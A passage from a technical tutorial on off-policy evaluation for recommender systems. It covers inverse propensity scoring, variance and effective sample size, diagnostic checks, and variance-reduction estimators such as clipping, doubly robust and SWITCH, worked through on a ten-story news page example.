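If one action succeeds 90% of the time and another 10%, the logging policy should take the better action with probability 0.96 when the candidate takes it with probability 0.9, and with probability 0.25 when the candidate takes it with probability 0.1. If the candidate always takes the same action, the logging policy given by the formula is the candidate itself, so collecting the data would require the live test that IPS is meant to postpone.

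An operator who retrains every five minutes doesn't know what the next candidate will be, but it will probably resemble the current policy. Douglas and colleagues suggest rules that favor actions with high predicted rewards to an adjustable degree. Some of these, such as choosing only among the top few actions, give the rest no chance. That can reduce the average error in a small log, but it is a poor choice for judging new policies. A candidate may be better because it shows a neglected story to readers who like it, and IPS would count every such visit as zero. Spreading a small share of the probability evenly over all actions avoids this.

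Some learning algorithms explore without randomising. An upper-confidence-bound method calculates an optimistic estimate for each action, higher where the data are thin, and takes the action with the highest estimate. This leads it to try uncertain actions, but its choice at any given moment is fixed. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) writes such a logging policy as a rule that puts probability 1 on one action. Every logged propensity is then 1 and every other action's is 0, so there is nothing to reweight, and the estimate only adds up the rewards where the candidate policy chooses the logged action. The operator can restore overlap by letting the method choose in, say, 90% of decisions and drawing an action at random in the others.

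Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026) say in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* that deterministic logging is common in large systems because random choice among so many options is inefficient and risky. Their estimator for ranked lists instead uses the randomness in users' clicks, since a user may click any item in a list. It weights each purchase by the probability of a click on that item under the candidate policy, divided by the probability under the old one. This assumes that a purchase after a click doesn't depend on the rest of the list, and it needs a good model of clicks. It doesn't help with the ten-story page, because the click is the reward there and IPS was meant to avoid modeling clicks.

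### When nobody recorded the propensities

Many older systems randomised their choices to some extent but didn't log the probabilities. An analyst can estimate them by counting. If 50 of 5,000 football followers saw the match report, its propensity for that group was about 0.01. This works only if the analyst groups the visits by everything that influenced the system's choice.

*Handling Confounding for Realistic Off-Policy Evaluation* (Sohoney, Prabhu and Chaoji, Amazon, 2018) shows that evaluation with IPS can otherwise be impossible. The proof uses a log of six records, treated as the entire population. The old system chose actions partly based on a feature with two values, and the candidate takes action A for the first value and B for the second.

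| Feature | Logged action | Reward | Candidate agrees | Propensity using the feature | Propensity ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | Yes | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | B | 0 | No | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | A | 0 | No | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | B | 1 | Yes | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | A | 1 | Yes | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | B | 1 | Yes | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The candidate's true value is 1. When the propensities are estimated with the feature, the four matching rewards are weighted by 3/2 each, and the estimate is 6/6. Without the feature, they are weighted by 2 each, and the estimate is 8/6. More data of the same kind would not correct this error. It comes from the estimated propensities, so the system would have avoided it by recording the propensity, 2/3, when it chose.

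The errors were large on real data too. On Amazon's payment page, where customers pick their own payment method, an estimate using three groups of features came within 1% of the true success rate. It was 31% too high with one group removed and 105% too high with two removed. In product search, estimates that left out the category ranked two policies in the opposite order from an earlier live test, while estimates using the full context correctly predicted the results of all three available live tests.

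Sohoney and colleagues recommend starting with every feature that might have affected the choice and removing features until the model predicts held-out actions less well. This procedure can't find a feature that was never recorded, and their results suggest that the decline in prediction is small even when a removed feature matters. On the payment page, removing the first group of features worsened the prediction score by less than half a percent, from 1.301 to 1.307, but put the estimate off by nearly a third.

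The average weight may not reveal such a feature either. It does in the six-record example, where it is 8/6, but only because the candidate uses the missing feature. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (Jeunen and London, 2023) proves that when propensities are estimated by counting, the average weight is 1 for every candidate that ignores the missing feature, however wrong the estimate is. In the paper's example, one action always succeeds with a niche group and always fails with everyone else, while the other succeeds 70% of the time with anybody. Suppose the niche group is a quarter of the audience and the old system chose the better action for each group 90% of the time. IPS with counted propensities then values the general action at 0.70, which is correct, and the niche action at 0.75, although its true value is 0.25.

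When the context is complete, counting corrects for chance variation in the log. If the match report happened to be shown to football followers 60 times instead of the expected 50, the recorded propensity of 0.01 gives those records too much total weight, while the counted propensity of 0.012 corrects for the surplus. *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) proves that in large logs estimated propensities can therefore give a less noisy answer than the true ones. In small logs, they introduce some bias.

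## Why the estimate is noisy, and how to measure the noise

The IPS estimate is unbiased, but a site has only one log, and the estimate from that log can be far from the true value. The *variance* measures this noise as the average squared distance between the estimate and the true value. It depends mainly on how large the importance weights get.

### The variance formula

Each record contributes $wr$, whose expected value is $V(\pi)$. If the records are independent, the variance of their average is the variance of one contribution divided by $n$:

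$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat V_{\text{IPS}}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathbf{E}[w^2 r^2] - V(\pi)^2\right)$$

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the first term is at most $\mathbf{E}[w^2]$, the mean squared weight. For clicks, $r^2 = r$, and if the click rate is roughly the same for every story and visitor, the first term is the click rate times $\mathbf{E}[w^2]$. With correct propensities,

$$\mathbf{E}[w^2] = \mathbf{E}_x \sum_a \mu(a \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x)}\right)^2 = \mathbf{E}_x \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x)}$$

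The right-hand side is the average weight of the actions the candidate would choose. It is high when the candidate often chooses actions that the logging policy rarely chose.

Agarwal and Kakade split the variance by where it comes from. With $v(x,a)$ for the expected reward of an action and $\sigma^2(x,a)$ for the variance of that reward,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat V_{\text{IPS}}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathbf{E}[w^2\sigma^2] + \mathrm{Var}(w v)\right)$$

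The term with $\sigma^2$ comes from chance in the rewards, such as whether a particular visitor clicks. The other term comes from which contexts arrive and which actions the logging policy draws, and it remains even when rewards are perfectly predictable. For example, if every visitor clicked on everything, the estimate would still vary with the average weight.

### Six hundred visits out of 100,000

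Suppose the ten-story page now explores in 20% of visits. It shows its default story with probability 0.82 and each of the others with probability 0.02. The candidate keeps the default on 70% of visits and picks another story on 30%, and the click rate is about 5% throughout. A matching record has a weight of 1/0.82, or 1.22, if it shows the default and 1/0.02, or 50, if it shows another story. The mean squared weight is therefore

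$$\mathbf{E}[w^2] = \frac{0.7}{0.82} + \frac{0.3}{0.02} \approx 0.9 + 15 = 15.9$$

The variance of one contribution is 0.05 × 15.9 − 0.05², or 0.79. If the candidate served the visit, the variance would be 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475, so the IPS estimate has about 17 times the variance of a live run with the same number of visits. With 100,000 visits, the standard error (the typical size of the error) is 0.28 percentage points for IPS and 0.07 for a live run.

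| Visits | Number | Weight | Share of total weight | Share of mean squared weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate and log both choose the default | 57,400 | 1.22 | 70% | 5% |
| Candidate and log choose the same other story | 600 | 50 | 30% | 95% |
| Candidate and log disagree | 42,000 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Nearly all the noise comes from the 600 visits in the middle row. They produce about 30 clicks, a number that typically varies by 5 or 6 from log to log, and each click moves the estimate by 0.05 points. This variation alone produces 0.27 points of noise, compared with 0.28 for the whole estimate.

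A rise in click rate from 5% to 5.25% is smaller than one standard error here. Detecting it with the same error rates as the A/B test would take about 930,000 logged visits, compared with 240,000 across both groups of the A/B test.

The large term in the mean squared weight is the share of visits on which the candidate differs from the default, times the number of stories, divided by the exploration rate. Halving the exploration rate therefore reduces accuracy as much as doubling the number of stories.

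| Stories | Exploration | Mean squared weight | 100,000 visits are worth | Expected clicks with large weights | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 15.9 | 6,300 | 30 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 10% | 30.8 | 3,250 | 15 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 2% | 151 | 660 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 20% | 151 | 660 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 1,501 | 67 | 0.3 | 2.7 |

In the last row, about three in four logs contain no click with a large weight, and these logs give an estimate of about 3.5%. A single large-weight click raises the estimate to 8.5%. Catalogues of this size are common. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) considers recommenders that choose among thousands or millions of items, many of which the logging policy rarely or never shows in some contexts.

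Frequent retraining makes the estimate less noisy because a new policy usually resembles the one before it. If the candidate departs from the default on only 3% of visits, the mean squared weight on the ten-story page falls to 2.7, and 100,000 visits give an effective sample size of 37,000. But with a tenth as many departures, each as good as before, the improvement shrinks tenfold, while the noise in the comparison with the log's own average shrinks only about threefold.

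### Effective sample size

The column headed "100,000 visits are worth" gives the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted records that would carry about as much information as the weighted log. The usual formula needs only the weights:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k w_k\right)^2}{\sum_k w_k^2} \approx \frac{n}{\mathbf{E}[w^2]}$$

*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) traces the effective sample size formula to a 1992 technical report by Augustine Kong and fills in the missing steps of the derivation. The formula applies to an estimate that divides by the total weight instead of by $n$, and it drops a term that links the weights to the rewards. For plain IPS on the ten-story page, the variance formula gives a slightly lower figure, 6,000 instead of 6,300.

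The effective sample size ignores the rewards, which can be misleading when they are rare. An effective sample of 6,300 visits contains about 315 clicks, but only about six purchases if one visitor in a thousand buys something. Elvira and colleagues suggest replacing $w_k$ with $w_k r_k$ in the formula. For clicks on the ten-story page, this gives an effective sample size of 315. The relative standard error is then 1/√315, or 5.6%, which matches the standard error of 0.28 points on a 5% click rate.

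The formula also never gives a value below 1, even when the true variance is infinite. In one of Elvira and colleagues' simulations, the samples came from a bell curve with a different center from the target curve. The formula overstated the effective sample size in every case, and by more as the curves moved apart. When the curves differed in width instead, the formula sometimes understated the effective sample size, so a low value doesn't always mean a bad estimate.

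### When the large weights are missing

The noise is easiest to underestimate when the largest weights are also the rarest, a pattern statisticians call a heavy tail. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a trial that assigns a new treatment to most patients with probability 1/5, but to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1000. To estimate the result of treating everyone, the analyst weights each treated patient by 5, or by 1,000 if the patient is in the high-risk group.

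Suppose the trial has 5,000 patients, 500 of them high-risk, and the treatment cures 60% of either group. In 61% of such trials, no high-risk patient gets the treatment. The estimate is then about 54%, with a standard error of 2.2 points calculated from the log, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 50% to 58%, which excludes the true value. The real standard error is 11 points. If one high-risk patient gets the treatment and recovers, the estimate rises by 20 points. The average over all possible trials is still 60%.

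With rewards between 0 and 1, a missing group can lower the estimate by at most its share of the population, which is 10 points here. For a small group this may not matter to the average, but if the treatment harmed high-risk patients, a log with none of them treated would contain no evidence of the harm.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that a variance calculated from the sample is an unreliable test of whether the sample is large enough. For any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the calculated variance will probably fall within it, however badly the sampled and target distributions match. The sizes in the proof are extremely large, but the problem also appears in samples of ordinary size. In their example, each draw is the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the draws are reweighted to represent a coin that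 lands heads 70% of the time. The standard error calculated from the draws stayed fairly small up to a million draws and was a misleading measure of the actual error.

Advertising data show the same effect. *Imitation-Regularized Offline Learning* (2019) reran a published analysis of a log from the advertising company Criteo. Results on different parts of the data were inconsistent, and from this the paper found that the confidence intervals were much too narrow. It attributes the narrow intervals to heavy-tailed weights that the analysis had not capped.

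An operator who knows the logging policy can account for weights that are missing from the log. For each logged context, the operator calculates the expected squared weight, $\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)^2/\mu(a \mid x)$, over all actions, including those the log doesn't show, and then averages the results. In the trial, this average is (4,500 × 5 + 500 × 1,000)/5,000, or 104.5, even if no high-risk patient received the treatment. The effective sample size is then 48, whereas the observed weights give 900. The calculation needs the probabilities of all the actions, which is another reason to record the policy identifier. It can't account for a kind of visitor who never appears in the log.

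### Checks to run before trusting an estimate

The analyst can run most of the checks on the weights alone. The table gives typical results for the page at 20% exploration, with ten stories and with a hundred, and for the trial in which no high-risk patient got the treatment.

| Check | Ten stories | Hundred stories | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weight | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Effective sample size, share of records | 6.3% | 0.7% | 18% |
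| Largest weight | 50 | 500 | 5 |
| Largest weight as share of total weight | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Share of the estimate from the top ten records | 10% | 30% | 2% |
| Agreement where the policies differ most | 600 of 30,000 | 60 of 30,000 | 0 of 500 |

The average weight should be close to 1, but how close depends on the spread of the weights. With ten stories, the average falls between 0.98 and 1.02 in 95% of logs, and with a hundred it falls between 0.92 and 1.08. In the trial, the expected range based on the observed weights is 0.95 to 1.05, so an average of 0.90 suggests that some large weights are missing. If the high-risk group were 2% of patients instead of 10%, the average would be 0.98, which is too close to 1 to reveal the problem.

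The trial looks the best of the three on effective sample size, largest weight and top-ten share. But these checks describe only the weights that occurred. The largest weight is more useful when compared with the largest possible weight, which is 1,000 in the trial.

Chatterjee and Diaconis recommend checking the largest weight's share of the total weight, averaged over repeated samples, and suggest a threshold of 1%. The page with a hundred stories passes at 0.5%, but its estimate depends heavily on about three clicks, each worth a tenth of the total. When rewards are rare, the analyst should therefore also check each reward's share of the estimate. Chatterjee and Diaconis also show that their check can fail when a single rare outcome carries half the total weight, because a moderately large sample will probably miss it. The average weight would reveal this problem, since it would be 0.5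 instead of the expected 1.

The agreement rate is the share of records in which the logged action matches the candidate's choice. On the ten-story page it is 58% overall, but 82% where the candidate keeps the default and 2% where it doesn't. Only the 2% figure is relevant to whether the candidate's changes are improvements. Splitting the rate by visitor group and comparing it with the rate the propensities predict shows which groups the log provides little information about.

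A 2026 medical study, *Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization*, shows why no single check is enough. It used similar weights because doctors had measured the blood marker BNP in only some cases. Capping the most extreme weights lowered the estimated positivity rate from 10.9% to 8.5%, even though neither the effective sample size (645 out of 1,767) nor the largest weight (23) looks alarming. The estimated chance of a measurement was below 1% in 626 cases, and doctors had measured BNP in only three of those.

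### How much of the noise is unavoidable

Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2016), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, asked how small an error any estimator can guarantee. They fix the distribution of contexts and both policies, and let the rewards follow any pattern in which an action's expected reward is between 0 and $R_{\max}(x,a)$ and its variance is at most $\sigma^2(x,a)$. Suppose the contexts vary continuously, so that no two are exactly alike, and the log is long enough. Then, under a mild condition on the tails of the weights, every estimator has some reward pattern for which its mean squared error is at least

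$$\frac{\mathbf{E}[w^2\sigma^2] + \mathbf{E}[w^2 R_{\max}^2]}{700\,n}$$

The worst-case error of IPS is at most a constant times the same expression, so no estimator can improve on its worst case by more than a constant factor. Wang writes in *Off-policy Learning in Theory and in the Wild* that "[t]he high variance is required."

The term with $R_{\max}$ remains even when rewards are deterministic. Suppose a separate hidden coin toss fixed the reward for each visitor-story pair in advance, at either 0 or the maximum. Because no context repeats, the log looks exactly as it would if the rewards were random, and one visitor's outcome doesn't help predict the next visitor's.

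The constant of 700 makes the bound a poor guide to the error on any particular log. For 100,000 visits to the ten-story page, the bound gives a minimum error of about 0.05 points, which is less than the error from running the candidate. The theorem shows how the error grows with the weights and shrinks as the log gets longer.

It also applies only to the worst case. If contexts repeat often, the analyst can average the rewards for each combination of context and action, and the term with $R_{\max}$ disappears. *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows that, without contexts and with a known logging policy, an estimator that switches between averaging the rewards for each action and importance weighting achieves the best possible rate at every sample size. For clicks the improvement may be small. On the ten-story page, randomness in the clicks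 accounts for 0.75 out of a total variance of 0.79, and averaging by context does not remove that part.

Older theory found IPS inefficient because it assumed that expected rewards change smoothly with the context. Wang and colleagues note that the estimators this theory favors perform poorly on finite logs, with a penalty that grows exponentially with the number of context features. They also show that combining the IPS weights with even a moderately good reward model can bring the error below that of IPS, although the worst-case rate stays the same. They leave open how low the error could go under realistic assumptions about rewards.

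## Reducing the variance

On the ten-story page with 20% exploration, 600 visits with weights of 50 produce nearly all the noise in the estimate. Most remedies either shrink those weights or subtract a prediction from the rewards that the weights multiply. Shrinking the weights usually adds bias, so a fair comparison uses the mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. Each remedy below is tested on the page's figures from the last section: 100,000 visits, a click rate of 5% for every story, a candidate that departs from the default story on 30% of visits, and an IPS standard error of 0.28 percentage points.

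### Clipping the weights

The simplest remedy caps every weight at a threshold $\tau$:

$$\hat V_{\text{clip}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \min(w_k, \tau)\, r_k$$

On the six-visit log, where IPS gave an impossible 1.04, a threshold of 2 lowers the weights of 5 to 2. The estimate becomes (1.25 + 2)/6, or 0.54, within the possible range of 0.33 to 0.67. Bottou and colleagues instead drop the records with large weights, which would give 1.25/6, or 0.21.

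If rewards can't be negative, clipping can only lower the expected estimate. On the ten-story page, a threshold of 10 makes each click on a non-default story count for 10 instead of 50. The standard error falls to 0.08 points, but the expected estimate falls from 5% to 3.8%. Clipping at 10 therefore reduces the mean squared error only if the log has fewer than about 5,000 visits, and a threshold that suits a small log can make the estimate from a large one much less accurate. The bias also grows as the candidate departs further from the default, so clipping can rank a better candidate below one that stays closer to the default.

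According to Wang, clipping works because expected rewards are assumed to lie between zero and a known maximum. When the log records costs instead of rewards, clipping lowers the estimated cost, which makes the candidate policy look better.

### Dividing by the total weight

Self-normalised IPS divides by the total weight instead of the number of records:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k r_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

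The six-visit log gives 6.25/12.5, or 0.50. That log happened to contain too many records with large weights, but the excess inflates both the numerator and the denominator, so much of its effect cancels. The estimate always lies between the smallest and largest rewards in the log.

How much self-normalising helps depends on how the analyst scores the outcome. On the ten-story page, it reduces the standard error only from 0.28 to 0.27 points. But if the analyst scored 1 for every visit without a click, the standard error would be 1.2 points with plain IPS and still 0.27 with self-normalising. Plain IPS is noisy when most rewards are far from zero, because the random variation in the total weight then multiplies a large number.

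Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024) note in *Δ-OPE* that the self-normalised estimate is unbiased only in the limit of a large log. It can also hide missing overlap. If no football follower ever saw the match report, self-normalising would value the engineer's original candidate at 10 clicks per hundred visits, the click rate of the other visitors, as if football followers clicked at the same rate. The analyst should therefore check the average weight before dividing by it.

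Subtracting a constant $\beta$ from every reward and adding it back afterwards has much the same effect:

$$\hat V_{\beta} = \beta + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k w_k (r_k - \beta)$$

This estimator is exactly unbiased for any $\beta$ fixed in advance, because the expected weight is 1. Jeunen and Ustimenko give a formula for estimating the $\beta$ that minimizes the estimator's variance, which they credit to Gupta and colleagues. On the six-visit log, the formula gives $\beta = 0.5$, and the estimate is again 0.50.

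### Adding a reward model

The doubly robust estimator replaces the constant with a reward model $\hat r(x,a)$, which can predict a different reward for each visitor and story:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k}\Big[\hat r(x_k,\pi) + w_k\big(r_k - \hat r(x_k,a_k)\big)\Big], \qquad \hat r(x,\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,\hat r(x,a)$$

The doubly robust estimator starts from a model's prediction for the candidate and uses IPS to estimate the error in that prediction. If the model predicts 0.5 for everything, the nonzero corrections on the six-visit log are +0.625, +2.5, −2.5 and −0.625, which cancel and leave an estimate of 0.50. This model happens to suit the log. A model that predicts 0.1 for everything gives an estimate of 0.93, and one that predicts 1 gives −0.04.

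Yet all three models give an unbiased estimate. Writing $v(x,a)$ for the true expected reward, the expected contribution of a record with context $x$ is

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,\hat r(x,a) + \sum_a \mu(a \mid x)\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x)}\big(v(x,a) - \hat r(x,a)\big) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, v(x,a)$$

The predictions cancel, however bad they are. If the log records $p$ when the true probability was $\mu$, the cancellation is incomplete and the bias is

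$$\mathbf{E}_x \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,\big(\hat r(x,a) - v(x,a)\big)\left(1 - \frac{\mu(a \mid x)}{p(a \mid x)}\right)$$

The bias of the doubly robust estimate is a product of the model's error and the propensity's error, so it is zero if either error is zero, which explains the name. Suppose the log records half the true propensity for stories with a 5% click rate. IPS estimates 10%, while a doubly robust estimate with a model that predicts 4% gives 6%. For an action the logging policy never takes, $\mu$ is zero and the bias equals the model's error.

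The proof treats the model as fixed before the records arrive. Dudík and colleagues suggest fitting it on one part of the log and evaluating the candidate on the other. Wang and colleagues also swap the two parts and average the results, so that every record contributes. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) points out that the candidate, too, must be independent of the records used to evaluate it. A site that retrains continuously can fit the model for each record using only earlier records. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits* (2021) proves that the estimate then stays unbiased even though the logging policy changes in response to the same data.

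Being unbiased doesn't make the estimate accurate. With correct propensities, Wang and colleagues give its variance as

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\mathbf{E}[w^2\sigma^2] + \mathrm{Var}_x\big(v(x,\pi)\big) + \mathbf{E}_x \mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\mu}\big[w(\hat r - v)\big]\Big)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the reward and $v(x,\pi)$ is the candidate's expected reward in context $x$. Only the last term depends on the model, and IPS amounts to using a model that predicts zero. Most of the noise on the ten-story page comes from randomness in the clicks, so even a perfect model lowers the standard error only from 0.28 to 0.27 points. A model that predicts 50% everywhere raises it to 0.61. Any constant prediction above 10%, twice the true click rate, is worse than no model.

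Published comparisons disagree about how much the model helps. Most of them turn a labelled dataset into a decision problem in which the labels are the actions and the correct one earns a reward of 1, so the researchers know every policy's true value. On ten such datasets, Wang and colleagues found that the doubly robust estimator easily outperformed IPS. Zhu (2026), in *From Weighting to Modeling*, used a linear model that fit poorly and found that the doubly robust estimator had a higher error than IPS on seven of nine datasets. On one set of handwritten digits, the errors were 0.051 for the doubly robust estimator and 0.033 for IPS. Zhu also reports a bias of 0.070 on another dataset, which shouldn't occur with known propensities and a separately fitted model, so the implementation may differ from the formula. When Zhu added noise to the propensities, so that both they and the model were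 inaccurate, the errors on the digits rose to 0.216 for the doubly robust estimator and 0.081 for IPS.

These benchmarks also favor reward models in general, because a correct label is always or nearly always rewarded, whereas visitors usually don't click even on stories that suit them.

### Using the model only where the weights are large

The doubly robust estimator still multiplies the randomness in the clicks by the full weights. Wang and colleagues' SWITCH estimator avoids this by using IPS for actions with weights up to $\tau$ and the reward model for the rest:

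$$\hat V_{\text{SWITCH}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \Big[ w_k r_k \mathbf{1}[w_k \le \tau] + \sum_a \pi(a \mid x_k)\,\hat r(x_k,a)\,\mathbf{1}[w(x_k,a) > \tau]\Big]$$

On the six-visit log with $\tau = 2$, visits 1 and 6 together contribute 1.25 through IPS. Each of the other four contributes 0.5, the model's prediction for the candidate's choice. The estimate is therefore 3.25/6, or about 0.54. Using the doubly robust formula instead of IPS for visits 1 and 6 gives 0.50.

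The bias is now the model's average error on the large-weight actions, multiplied by how often the candidate chooses them. A larger log does not reduce this bias unless the model also improves.

| Estimator on the ten-story page | Bias (points) | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Clipped at 10 | −1.20 | 0.08 | 1.20 |
| Self-normalised | About 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
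| Doubly robust, model predicts 5% | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Doubly robust, model predicts 50% | 0 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| SWITCH at 10, model half a point too high | +0.15 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

SWITCH has the lowest total error here, but its bias is more than half the improvement the operator wants to detect (from 5% to 5.25%).

To choose the threshold, Wang and colleagues try 21 values between the smallest and largest weights and keep the one with the lowest sum of estimated variance and squared worst-case bias. For the worst case, they assume the model is wrong by the maximum reward on every large-weight action. This is very cautious for clicks. With a maximum of 1, the worst-case bias on the ten-story page is 0.3, and the rule would use the model only in logs of eight visits or fewer. An operator who knew that no story's expected click rate exceeds 10% could set the maximum to 0.1, and the rule would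 then use the model in logs of up to about 830 visits.

The cautious estimate of the bias helped in the benchmarks, where the doubly robust version of SWITCH beat all the other methods. A tuning rule with a more optimistic estimate tended to use the model alone, without the weights.

Su, Dimakopoulou and colleagues (2019), in *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage*, replace the sharp switch with a gradual one. They keep the doubly robust formula but use a smaller weight $\hat w$, which introduces a bias of

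$$\big|\mathbf{E}[(\hat w - w)(r - \hat r)]\big|$$

They then ask which $\hat w$ minimises an upper bound on the mean squared error. If the analyst assumes nothing about the model's quality, the answer is ordinary clipping, $\min(w,\lambda)$. If the bound takes the model's fit into account, the answer is

$$\hat w = \frac{\lambda w}{w^2 + \lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 25$, a weight of 1.22 becomes 1.15, a weight of 5 becomes 2.5, and a weight of 50 becomes 0.5, so the record with the largest IPS weight now has the smallest weight. At $\lambda = 0$ the estimate depends only on the model, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches the ordinary doubly robust estimate. With the constant model, the estimate from the six-visit log is 0.50 for every $\lambda$ because the model's errors cancel in pairs.

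Su and colleagues found that doubly robust estimators with shrunken weights typically outperformed existing estimators across 108 experimental conditions based on nine datasets. They also found that a reward-model training method designed for the ordinary doubly robust estimator performed poorly with shrunken weights, so an analyst should test the reward model and the weighting together.

### Estimating the difference between two policies

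An operator deciding whether to deploy a candidate needs to know how much better it is than the baseline. Jeunen and Ustimenko estimate that difference directly. With $\pi_b$ for the baseline,

$$\hat\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \frac{\pi(a_k \mid x_k) - \pi_b(a_k \mid x_k)}{p_k}\, r_k$$

Wherever the two policies make the same choice, the record contributes nothing, and neither does its noise. The variance of the difference is

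$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat V(\pi)) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat V(\pi_b)) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\hat V(\pi), \hat V(\pi_b)\big)$$

which is smaller than the variance of the candidate's own estimate if the baseline's variance is less than twice the covariance.

$\hat\Delta$ equals the difference between two separate IPS estimates, but its margin of error improves because the analyst no longer treats two closely related estimates as independent. The benefit depends on where the policies differ. If the baseline always shows the default story on the ten-story page, the standard error of the difference is still 0.28 points, because the noise comes from visits where only the candidate departs from the default. The benefit is larger when the site compares two successive candidates that both depart from the default on 30% of visits and choose different non-default stories on only 3% of visits. The standard error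 of their difference is then 0.12 points, while treating the estimates as independent would give 0.40.

Subtracting a constant $\beta$ from the rewards keeps the estimate unbiased because the difference in weights averages zero. On the six-visit log, the candidate's estimated lead over the logging policy is 0.54 clicks per visit without this correction and 0 with the best constant, 0.5.

In Jeunen and Ustimenko's simulations with 5 to 15 actions, the version with the constant had the lowest error and the narrowest intervals. In a second simulation with continuous actions, separate intervals for the two policies always overlapped, so they never showed the true difference. Requiring the intervals not to overlap is stricter than necessary, which exaggerates the contrast.

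The live results, from a short-video platform with over 160 million monthly users, are weaker evidence. One policy was trained to maximise a lower bound on its value, and another to maximise a lower bound on its improvement over production. Over two weeks, the 95% interval for the rise in the target metric was 0.04% to 0.27% for the first policy and 0.14% to 0.32% for the second. The intervals overlap, and the tests differed in size, with 6.4 million and 14.8 million users respectively. The tests also measured how well the policies performed rather than how accurately either method had estimated their values.

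### Thousands of actions

With 1,000 stories and 20% exploration, a match on a non-default story has a weight of 5,000, and the standard error is 2.7 points. One way out is to weight groups of actions instead of single ones:

$$\hat V_{\text{group}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \frac{\pi(g_k \mid x_k)}{\mu(g_k \mid x_k)}\, r_k$$

Here $g_k$ is the group that contains the logged action, and a policy's probability for a group is the sum of its probabilities for the actions in that group. If the site sorts the stories into ten sections of 100, every section without the default story has a probability of 0.02. The largest weight falls to 50 and the standard error to 0.28 points, as on the ten-story page. The site doesn't have to explore a new story separately, as long as the log contains others from its section.

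The method assumes that, for a given visitor, all the stories in a section have the same expected reward. Otherwise the bias is

$$\mathbf{E}_x \sum_g \pi(g \mid x)\big(\bar v_\mu(x,g) - \bar v_\pi(x,g)\big)$$

where $\bar v_\mu$ and $\bar v_\pi$ are the group's average expected rewards under the logging policy's and the candidate's mix of stories. If the candidate finds the stories with an 8% click rate in sections that average 5%, the estimate is 0.9 points too low. If a fault makes it pick stories with a 2% click rate from the same sections, the estimate is 0.9 points too high. The two candidates look identical.

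An embedding applies the same idea more finely by describing each action with a list of features, such as topic and length. The weight then compares how often the two policies produce those features. Adding features reduces the bias but increases the variance. Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito (2026) caution in *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* that useful structure of this kind cannot always be learned.

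A reward model can estimate the differences in reward within a group, while the group weights correct the model's overall level. The estimate is then unbiased if the model gets those differences right, even when its predictions for the whole group are too high or too low. Natsubori and colleagues adapt this idea from OffCEM, an earlier estimator for large action sets. Aouali instead uses only a reward model, which shares information between related actions. This removes the need for full overlap, but there are no weights to correct the model's errors.

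Ranked lists need a different assumption. There are 30,240 ways to fill five places in order from ten stories, but only 50 story-place pairs. Su and colleagues build on an estimator that assumes a list's expected reward is the sum of contributions from the pairs it contains. The estimator's variance grows far more slowly with list length than that of IPS, but the estimate is biased if, for example, two similar stories take clicks from each other.

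### Logs from several logging policies

A site that frequently retrains its policy has logs from many policies. Suppose half the records of football followers come from a policy that showed the match report with probability 0.01, and half from one that showed it with probability 0.5. For a candidate that always shows it, the weights are 100 in the first log and 2 in the second, and the mean squared weight over both is 51. Discarding the first log would reduce the variance roughly thirteenfold.

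*Balanced* IPS uses both logs. It divides by the average probability across the policies, 0.255, so every matching record has a weight of 3.9, and the mean squared weight is also 3.9. *Weighted* IPS computes a separate estimate from each log and gives the noisier estimates less influence. The two methods do equally well here, but neither is always better.

Huh and Seo (2026), in *Variational Approach to Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger Off-Policy Evaluation*, derive a combination whose variance in large logs is at most that of either method. With $\bar\mu$ for the average of the $K$ logging policies, weighted by their numbers of records, the estimate is

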